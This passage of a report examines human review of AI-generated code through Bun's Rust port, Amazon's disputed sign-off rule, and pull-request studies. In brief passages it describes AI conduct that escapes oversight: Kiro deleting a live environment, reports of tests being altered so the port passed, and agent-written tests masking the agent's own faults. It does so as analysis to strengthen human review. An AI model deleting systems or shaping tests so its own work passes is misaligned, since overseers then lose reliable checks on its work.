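The total number of faults from the port is unknown. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a third-party summary of Bun's commits, lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week of the merge, but does not indicate whether the port introduced them or they were already in the Zig code. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude Code Security, another Anthropic product, and addressed the findings, but Sumner does not say how many there were or how serious they were. In September, his release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for 202 more issues, but it is unclear how many of these came from the port.

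The team has also added a program that feeds generated input to Bun's parsers around the clock, and Claude proposes fixes for the bugs it finds. After 100 billion runs, this had produced about 15 pull requests, which people review. The program finds bugs by triggering crashes, whereas another Claude reviewer would have to recognise the mistake in the code.

### Can passing tests replace review?

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the test suite ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any of them to get the port through. heise reports complaints that the team had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, because a changed test is neither skipped nor deleted. A person should read every changed test, even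 if they only sample the rest of the port, because the case for merging depended largely on the test results.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, attacks this reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. The question is fair, although his description of the new code as "unreviewed" ignores the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading.

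A port has an easier standard to meet than a new program. The tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, bugs included, and Sumner relied on Rust's compiler to prevent many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. But tests can only show matching behavior in the situations they cover, and all 19 regressions were in code that had passed them.

Tests are weaker evidence for ordinary changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Most of the patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

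They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for disagreement among reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

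The gap for Bun was probably smaller. The human-written originals in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. Bun's tests, by contrast, covered a whole program, and Claude revised its work many times. Still, maintainers may object to confusing code or poor design choices, which passing tests can't rule out.

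*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower at its main task. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't reach, and most of the tests included with the changes also passed on the old, slow code. A person had accepted these changes too, so a merge doesn't prove that someone reviewed the code carefully.

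Maintainers also ask for things the usual tests leave out. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects such requests from real reviews and turns them into separate tests for 303 repair tasks. Teams could also write tests for requirements their reviewers keep repeating, which would give reviewers more time for what tests can't check.

### Can the team maintain code that nobody has read in full?

Liu worries most about the years after the merge. He argues that tests check known behaviour, but some of a program's rules are known only to its authors and span many functions. Claude could translate each function correctly and still break such a rule. If a strange failure then appears under heavy load, an engineer will have to fix it in code that nobody has read in full. Since the takeover, he adds, that risk falls on everyone who runs Bun in their products.

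Sumner replies that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because Claude translated it almost line by line and kept its structure. This is a good argument when the change is a port, and the team found and fixed the 19 regressions. But most of those came from lines that looked the same and behaved differently, so engineers who trust the resemblance could overlook such faults.

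Experience since the merge mostly favours the defenders. Prisma, a database company that also hosts applications, had memory leaks and connection failures with the old version and found that the Rust version handled the same situations "perfectly". Sumner says that Bun 1.4, the first stable Rust release, fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In July the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust code in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Widespread use without obvious trouble is good evidence that the code handles everyday tasks, but weaker evidence about rare failures or weaknesses that an attacker would have to look for.

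Few teams could copy the method safely. Gergely notes that it needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely strong set of tests. Sumner had both, as well as a working program to compare the new one with. The online shop has no older version of its partial refund feature, so if the developer's tests leave out the manager check, the developer cannot find the mistake by comparing versions.

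## Amazon's reported senior sign-off rule

Many people who use coding agents have far less experience than Jarred Sumner, who knew Bun well enough to judge Claude's port. In March 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement.

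### The outages and the briefing note

Amazon's shopping website and app broke down for nearly six hours on 5 March. Customers could not complete purchases, open their accounts or see prices, and Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), it was one of four high-severity incidents in one week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported losses as 6.3 million orders on 5 March and 120,000 on 2 March, when the checkout showed wrong delivery times.

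Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw his email and a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning a single fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It did not name the incidents, so it does not show whether AI tools played any part on 5 March.

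Roytburg reports that the newspaper also saw a later version of the document that no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credits CNBC with the same finding. Amazon may have removed an embarrassing admission or corrected a mistake, and the published reports do not establish which.

Copies of the Financial Times article word the rule differently. In the text that SoylentNews (2026) took from the technology site Ars Technica, junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" approval from more senior ones. A copy on a mailing list has only "require", which could describe an existing practice. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims. This wording may be one of the corrections, but that is a guess.

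It is also unclear who could approve. Taken literally, "more senior" might allow a mid-level engineer to approve a junior engineer's work. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* interprets the rule as requiring a senior engineer's approval every time, in addition to Amazon's ordinary code review.

### What Amazon disputes

Amazon replied on its website that much of the coverage was wrong. Its denials are narrower than they first appear:

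| Reported claim | Amazon's reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of incidents | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools | The reply covers about a week of outages, but the reported trend went back to the third quarter of 2025 |
| AI-written code caused outages | None of the incidents involved AI-written code | Outsiders cannot check this without the incident reports |
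| Junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools | An older rule, or one team's practice, could still exist |
| The outages involved Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business | They affected only the retail business | AWS had a separate incident with an AI tool in December 2025 |

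In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. An accident investigator would probably record two causes, the bad advice that led to the error and the missing safeguards that let it spread.

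Amazon's statements about the approval rule also differ slightly. A spokesperson told Canadian Occupational Safety it was inaccurate that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for *every* AI-assisted change, which doesn't rule out a requirement for some changes. The statement on Amazon's website comes closer to ruling that out. The rule is worth studying as a design that other companies might copy, but there isn't enough support to cite it as established Amazon policy.

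### The 90-day reset

Soon after the meeting, several outlets reported on internal documents about a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' orders and payments. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, engineers had to get additional approvals for critical changes, document the changes in internal tools and follow automated reliability checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as calling these temporary practices "controlled friction".

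Amazon's denial is consistent with the additional approvals if the reset applied to every critical change on those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. In that case, Amazon added approvals, but none specifically for people who use AI.

A 90-day reset starting in mid-March would have ended in mid-June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, and no public data compare outages before and after the reset or the reported sign-off rule. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret. Four serious incidents in one week is unusual, so incidents would probably have become less frequent anyway, and the reset changed approvals, documentation and automated checks at the same time. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents per thousand changes, with AI-assisted changes counted separately and the same definition of "serious" throughout.

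Amazon may have such figures. After an earlier incident, a spokesperson said the company had not seen "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools, and Amazon stood by that statement in March. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company gave no data for an independent analysis. It remains unproven whether AI tools made Amazon's outages more frequent.

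### Does seniority make a reviewer qualified?

The reported rule goes further than GitHub's ban on counting the requester's approval, because the reviewer must be more experienced as well as a different person. This makes sense because coding agents mean that a junior engineer's skill no longer limits what he can submit. He can submit a complicated change to a payment system that he couldn't have written or explained, and a colleague at his own level may not understand it either.

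An auditor can also easily check a reviewer's rank afterwards, because staff records show the grade the reviewer held on the day of the approval. A vaguer requirement such as "suitably experienced" is harder to check.

But rank is only a rough guide to who can judge a particular change. At the online shop, a mid-level engineer who has worked on refunds for three years will probably review the refund feature better than a senior engineer from the search team. A company could require approval from a code owner of a certain grade, so that the reviewer has both general experience and knowledge of that part of the program.

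The reported rule also doesn't ensure that the approver is independent. The published wording doesn't stop a senior engineer from telling a junior colleague exactly what to ask the agent for and then approving the result. Senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes need no extra approval, although an experienced engineer running a dozen agents may produce more unread code than any junior engineer. Ordinary review might cover these cases, but only if people who directed the work can't review it.

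### Which changes are AI-assisted?

An engineer or a tool has to identify a change as AI-assisted before the rule can apply. For agents on developers' own computers, identification usually depends on voluntary labels, which many Linux kernel contributors left out.

Amazon's engineers would have had a stronger reason to leave out the label than Linux contributors did, since including it would have meant waiting for a senior colleague. They also had reasons to use AI as much as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that it emerged in May 2026 that some employees were using AI tools unnecessarily to raise their scores on internal dashboards. Rewarding AI use while delaying changes that involve it encourages people to use the tools without disclosing it in their pull requests. The usage data could show who had used AI on a given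 day, but not necessarily for which change.

"AI-assisted" is also vague. It clearly covers a function that an agent wrote, and perhaps a line that an autocomplete tool finished. In the incident Amazon described, the AI tool gave advice but wrote none of the code, so a rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied. A rule on AI-assisted changes might have applied, but only if the engineer considered asking the tool a question to be assistance and mentioned it.

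### How many senior engineers would the rule need?

Suppose a department has 120 junior and mid-level engineers and 20 senior ones. Each junior or mid-level engineer finishes two changes a day, AI tools contribute to three quarters of them, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. These numbers are assumptions, not Amazon's figures. The daily work for the senior engineers is then:

120 × 2 × 0.75 = 180 changes

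180 × 30 minutes = 90 hours, or 4.5 hours for each senior engineer

If each of the 20 senior engineers can spare two hours a day, they will review 80 changes a day and leave 100 waiting. After a five-day week, 500 will be waiting. To keep up, the department would need 45 senior engineers, or the 20 would have to cut each review to about 13 minutes, which may be enough for a simple change but is hardly enough for a change to the checkout.

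A company also needs its senior engineers when something breaks. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. Last Week in AWS, a publication that follows Amazon's cloud business, objects that mandatory review needs the people the company has been laying off. This objection is plausible but hard to measure, because the reports do not give the number of senior engineers who left. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, though Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers.

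Overloaded reviewers can shorten the queue by approving changes without reading them. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One person's impression does not show how common this is, but a sign-off rule with too few reviewers would make skipping the review more tempting.

Managers could add to the temptation by counting sign-offs, because a senior engineer who has to approve 20 changes a day can meet that target most easily by not reading them. Amazon revised its guidelines for software developers in October 2026. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presented the revised guidelines as putting outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. According to Tom's Hardware, the guidelines call counts of code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed"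 measures when managers separate them from results.

### Who wrote the code, or what it could damage?

The reported sign-off rule depends on how an engineer produced a change, while the reset depended on which system the change affected. This choice affects the review workload. To estimate by how much, assume that 15% of the same imaginary department's 240 daily changes affect critical systems, that AI tools contribute to three quarters of those too, and that a critical change takes 45 minutes to review.

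| Changes that need senior approval | Reviews per day | Hours per senior engineer per day |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-assisted changes | 180 | 4.5 |
| All changes to critical systems | 36 | 1.35 |
| AI-assisted changes to critical systems | 27 | About 1 |

Only the rule for all AI-assisted changes exceeds the two hours available. Requiring senior approval only for critical changes that are AI-assisted, rather than for every critical change, saves each senior engineer about 20 minutes a day. But the department then has to identify which changes are AI-assisted, and nine human-written changes to critical systems go without senior review each day. The time saved seems too small to justify this. The calculation leaves out the senior engineers' own changes. If agents doubled everyone's output, reviewing all critical changes would also exceed the limit, at 2.7 hours a day.

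The best argument for a rule based on authorship is that the requester may not have read or understood the agent's code, wherever it is in the program. Such a rule also covers systems that nobody has recognised as dangerous. It makes most sense as a temporary measure while a company learns how its new tools fail, and Amazon's briefing note described safeguards for some uses of AI as "not yet fully established". Labelling AI-assisted changes would also let the company compare them with other changes, and the dispute over Amazon's outages lacks that evidence.

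A rule based on risk treats changes by people and agents alike, because customers lose their orders whichever one made the mistake. It is also much easier to enforce, because a merge gate on the refunds folder applies whether or not a developer discloses using an agent. Amazon's explanation of its AI-related incident supports this approach, since the company blamed the systems that let one error spread.

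In December, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated a working environment, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user error in setting access permissions. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Whether this review is required depends on what a person or tool could damage. Approving code before a merge would not help if an agent can delete a live system directly.

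But a company that bases review on risk has to know which changes are risky. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* traces them to a data file and a control setting. At the time, such configuration changes could reach the whole network at once, whereas Cloudflare released software gradually. It has since identified its high-risk types of configuration change and built a tool that releases them in stages, monitors the network and reverses a change if problems appear. Staff can add other types that they find to be dangerous, but sometimes they will learn this from an outage.

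For most teams, risk is the better basis for requiring senior approval, and ordinary independent review is enough for other changes. The shop could require a senior member of the payments team to approve any change to refunds, and let any qualified independent reviewer approve a new help page. It should still record agent use where its tools can do so automatically, because it may want to compare failure rates later.

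## How often people review agent code: one company and public GitHub

Outsiders can't check how Amazon's engineers review AI-assisted changes, but a smaller software company gave researchers more than two years of its pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell by about a quarter. Other researchers counted reviews on public GitHub and found that people took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in human-written ones from the same projects, but many of their comments were instructions to the agent.

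### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers and other technical staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm set no limit on spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used Cursor and Claude Code each month. It took no part in the analysis.

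The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

Developers started using the tools at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each person's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is:

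log(monthly pull requests) = the developer's usual level + the effect of the month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI wrote for them earlier)

"Uses AI" is 1 or 0. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is about 1.46. The model therefore links AI use to a 46% increase in a developer's output, and the rest of the doubling to changes that affected everyone at the same time. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The raw increase matters most for reviewers, because they had to deal with all the extra code whatever its cause.

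### Who reviewed the extra code?

The number of active developers also rose, so the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of pull requests with a review that included a written comment, rather than only a silent approval, fell from about 39% to 21%.

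The percentages alone don't show how much work people were still doing, because the number of pull requests grew. The table applies these shares to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What the pull request received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| A silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
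| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, so the decline does not mean they stopped caring about review. But most of the additional reviews were silent approvals, and the number of pull requests with no human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

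By the end, more than two thirds of the company's human reviews were silent approvals. An auditor can't tell from a silent approval whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

About 15% of pull requests were never merged. Even if nobody reviewed any of those, at least a fifth of the merged ones had no human review. For these changes, either no merge gate required a person's approval or someone bypassed one that did. Some of these merges followed company policy, because late in the period the firm began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

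Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written work less attention than other work. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. Human review declined across the company's code, including code people still wrote by hand.

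At the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, this threshold peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more of them merged without a human comment, not because careful review got faster.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

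Two rough measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality here because the company had changed how it decided what to merge. If reviewers become more lenient, or software approves changes automatically, the rate can stay high while the code gets worse.

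Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If weaker review had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, engineers would probably have reverted more changes. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the researchers interpret it the same way.

But the number of failures can grow even when the revert rate stays flat. If the online shop merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, its revert rate is 2%. If it later merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the rate is still 2%, but customers may run into three times as many faults. At the company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times after people adopted AI, though all pull requests rose by 1.8 times.

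Engineers can also fix a faulty change with a new one rather than reverting it. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the number that added features. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors were mostly just busier. This comparison leaves out fixes by colleagues, who may be the ones to discover the fault.

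The revert figures also do not show which changes people undid, because He and colleagues counted how many pull requests were reverts without tracing each one to the change it removed. If Sam reverts code written by Priya's agent, the revert counts among Sam's pull requests.

Faults also don't lead to reverts until someone notices them. The missing manager check in the refund example could let junior staff approve large refunds for months without causing an error message. A problem that makes the code harder to maintain might take even longer to notice.

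The flat revert rate doesn't prove that the lost human reviews were worthless. AI reviewers or tests may have caught the same faults, or people may have stopped reviewing mainly the changes that were least likely to go wrong. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to send similar changes through different kinds of review and compare the results. A low revert rate also wouldn't show an auditor whether a qualified person examined a particular change.

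### Agent pull requests on public GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. They came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that identifies those written by agents, and were all in repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like).

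Most of the remaining pull requests had comments only from AI reviewers. People alone reviewed 1,316, and people and AI systems both reviewed another 4,034, so people took part in reviewing 5,350, or 15.9% of the total.

Repositories where the collection also has human-written pull requests give a fairer comparison than this low figure, which might suggest that people ignore agents' work. The last row of the table is the total minus those repositories.

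| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | Any human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by agents | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, in the shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, in the shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |
| By agents, in the other repositories | 23,980 | 74.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% |

Within the shared repositories, human involvement was almost the same for pull requests by agents and by people. The overall figure is low because only about one in ten agent pull requests in the other repositories had any human involvement. These projects may have a single maintainer or rarely review changes. A project's review practices therefore seem to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code, although Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

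Their count also mixes merged pull requests with rejected and abandoned ones, for which a missing review matters much less.

The clearest difference was in how often people's comments steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a failing check. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests did this, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. The researchers classified the comments using text rules, which agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of 800 comments. A comment that steers an agent shows that someone was paying attention, but that person may no longer be an independent reviewer, as when Sam told Copilot to leave out old orders.

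The rules put every comment that was neither steering nor a command to other automated tools into one category, which includes detailed criticism of the design but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). People left about 0.43 of these comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. They were involved in both kinds of pull request at equal rates, but discussed agents' code less.

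### Which changes do projects merge without review?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged changes. They sampled 3,000 public repositories that had pull requests by both agents and people, and retrieved the histories of 2,860 up to February 2026.

In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Duma and colleagues collected their data in 2025, so the 61% they found probably describes an early period rather than the current rate.

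Projects also took longer to merge pull requests. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time rose from about 20 minutes to two to three hours for agent pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones. Longer waits don't prove that people read more carefully, but few people can find, study and approve a pull request within 20 minutes of its opening.

In projects that merged some changes without review, the share of agents' changes that went unreviewed depended heavily on the type of change. People had not reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to the automated build and test setup. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects are choosing which agent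 changes to review based on how risky they seem.

That is a sensible way to use scarce time, but tests are a questionable place to save it. A faulty test does not break the product directly, but it can stop the team from noticing faults in every later change it was supposed to check. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also make the same mistake in both. If the shop's agent wrote a test that required a junior employee's 250-euro refund to succeed, the code would pass despite the missing manager check.

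Refactorings are risky too, because ordinary tests may miss a change in behaviour, as they did in the Bun rewrite.

Human oversight thus rose on public GitHub while it fell at the company in He and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the public projects started from a period when some maintainers merged agents' work almost immediately, while the company started from nearly universal human review and then received three times as many pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers of agents' code and found that they approved more and commented less over time. On public projects, more pull requests could therefore have a reviewer while each review becomes less thorough.

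### What reviewers feel, say and do

Review counts will overstate how well people check agents' work if tidy code makes reviewers less careful. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study, gives some reason to worry about this, because its reviewers felt better about approving agents' code even though the code was redundant.

Many programmers describe the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues collected opinions from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, and sorted them with help from an AI system. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and others described colleagues who skim because they have too much to read. The researchers combined such claims into a theory that heavy workloads and tidy-looking code both make reviews shallower. They present the theory as a set of claims for others to test. Some of the writers sell review tools, so the number of people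 making a claim is not evidence that it is true.

When surveyed, reviewers say they are stricter with agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey as their *Plausible Is Not Enough*, since both cover 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests.

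| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for refactoring, which suggests reviewers know that passing tests can prove little there. Yet some public projects merged 41% of agents' refactorings without review. The survey covered different people, and those who answer a survey about code review may be more conscientious than average. Its question about AI-written code also asked specifically about an explanation from a person, so the true gap may be smaller.

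According to Rahman and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues' *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The number of rounds is a poor measure of how carefully people read the code, because extra rounds could mean closer attention, a worse first version, or a reviewer repeating a comment that the agent had misunderstood. The study by He and colleagues found no such increase in rounds at their company, only more comments and longer waits.

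Many reviewers also set conditions for starting on a pull request. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Two thirds wanted the automated tests to pass before they started a review, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Almost 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a pull request if its description was vague or looked AI-generated. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions whoever had written the code.

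These conditions move some of the work back to the requester. Otherwise, the reviewer might have to work out what the code is for and who will repair it later. One respondent said they did not treat a mostly AI-generated change as ready for review if no human could explain or maintain it. The Linux kernel project makes a similar demand of its contributors.

Few projects have turned such expectations into written rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring independent review, because the human involved may be the person who requested the change.

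### Unrecorded reading and wrong labels

Duma and colleagues count the 61% of pull requests without comments as unreviewed, because their data don't show whether anyone read them. A maintainer can study a change and merge it without commenting, so the share that nobody read must be lower.

The measured review rate depends heavily on what counts as a review. He et al. count silent approvals as human reviews, which gives 68% for their company in April 2026. If they had required a written comment, the figure would have been about 21%. Comparing the company's 68% with the 16% or 30% from public GitHub therefore doesn't show that companies review more.

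In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 of the 9,799 agent pull requests they describe as human-reviewed. A third of the rejected ones they read had neither comments nor failed tests to explain the decision, so the "human-reviewed" label evidently does not guarantee that someone left a comment.

Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a correction. Those changes may have been right the first time, or nobody may have looked hard enough to object. Reviewers had visibly requested or made changes in 29 of the 49 merged pull requests by Copilot, but in only one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. The researchers suspect that this difference partly reflects the projects that use each agent, so it would be unfair to rank the agents' code by it.

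Authorship labels are also unreliable. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests, almost one in six, from the human-written group because agents had made them, which left 5,574. At the company, 113 developers had no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, but 36 of them had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. On public GitHub, an agent that runs on a developer's computer and commits under her name may leave no trace. Such errors mix agents' work into the human group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

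### Was the reviewer independent of the requester?

Of these counts, only the one by Agarwal and colleagues comes close to measuring reviewer independence. They recorded who took part in reviewing each merged pull request and averaged the results across projects so that a few huge projects would not dominate them.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
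| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as the author, someone else took part in 25.4% of agents' changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. The difference remained in comparisons within the same projects, so it isn't only because one-person projects use more agents.

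If the agent counts as the author, the result reverses. A review by the person who started the agent then counts as independent, and 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with the same 48.0% of human-written changes. Whether independent review has become rarer or more common therefore depends on who counts as the author, which PCI DSS leaves open. Counting the person who started the agent as the author again fits the purpose of independent review better.

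Even 25.4% is probably too high for strictly independent review. The other person may have steered the agent or only written "thanks". Copilot also opens pull requests under its own account, so the researchers' rule may sometimes count the person who requested the change as another person when she comments on it. But the figure leaves out any colleague who read the change and merged it without comment.

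The other studies do not establish whether reviewers were independent. Duma and colleagues do not separate the requester from other people, so some of their human reviews may be a developer talking to her own agent. At the company, most approvals probably came from someone other than the requester, since GitHub does not let people approve pull requests they opened. But He and colleagues did not check whether the approver had helped direct the agent. None of the studies tested whether the reviewer was qualified to judge the code.

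A company could measure independent review better from its own records by counting the merged changes whose final version an independent reviewer approved. It should count tests, security code and other sensitive areas separately, because a high overall rate can hide a folder that nobody reviews. For agents on developers' own computers, the company would first have to start recording who instructed them.

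## AI reviewers that can block or approve a merge

The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to let software approve some pull requests. GitHub and Anthropic have since released AI reviewers whose approval can count towards a merge, and OpenAI reportedly uses one that can stop its own engineers from merging. An AI reviewer whose approval counts can take the place of a human reviewer, whereas one that can only block adds a condition to the merge gate.

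### Copilot's approvals

Every review by GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not affect the merge gate. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number. GitHub leaves this off by default.

An enterprise's administrators can keep the feature off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn it on for all its repositories or only some, or leave the decision to repository administrators, who can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The online shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its refunds folder. GitHub's announcement doesn't cover what happens if one pull request changes both, so the shop should test that before relying on the limit.

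According to the announcement, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if someone pushes new commits afterward, "just like a human reviewer's". But GitHub dismisses human approvals only if the team has turned on a setting to do so. The announcement is unclear about whether Copilot's approvals depend on the same setting, so turning it on is the safest choice.

It is also unclear whether Copilot may approve pull requests from its own coding agent. GitHub announced that it had replaced Copilot's limited automatic review of the agent's pull requests with a full one, but that announcement doesn't cover approvals, and the one about approvals doesn't mention the agent. If GitHub allows this, Priya could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it herself, although her own approval would not count. A team can test this in a test repository.

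GitHub Actions workflows can also submit approvals, so a developer could use one to approve a change that no other person had reviewed. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but let these approvals count by default so that existing workflows would not break (GitHub, 2022). An auditor should check this setting as well as the one for Copilot.

### OpenAI's blocking reviewer

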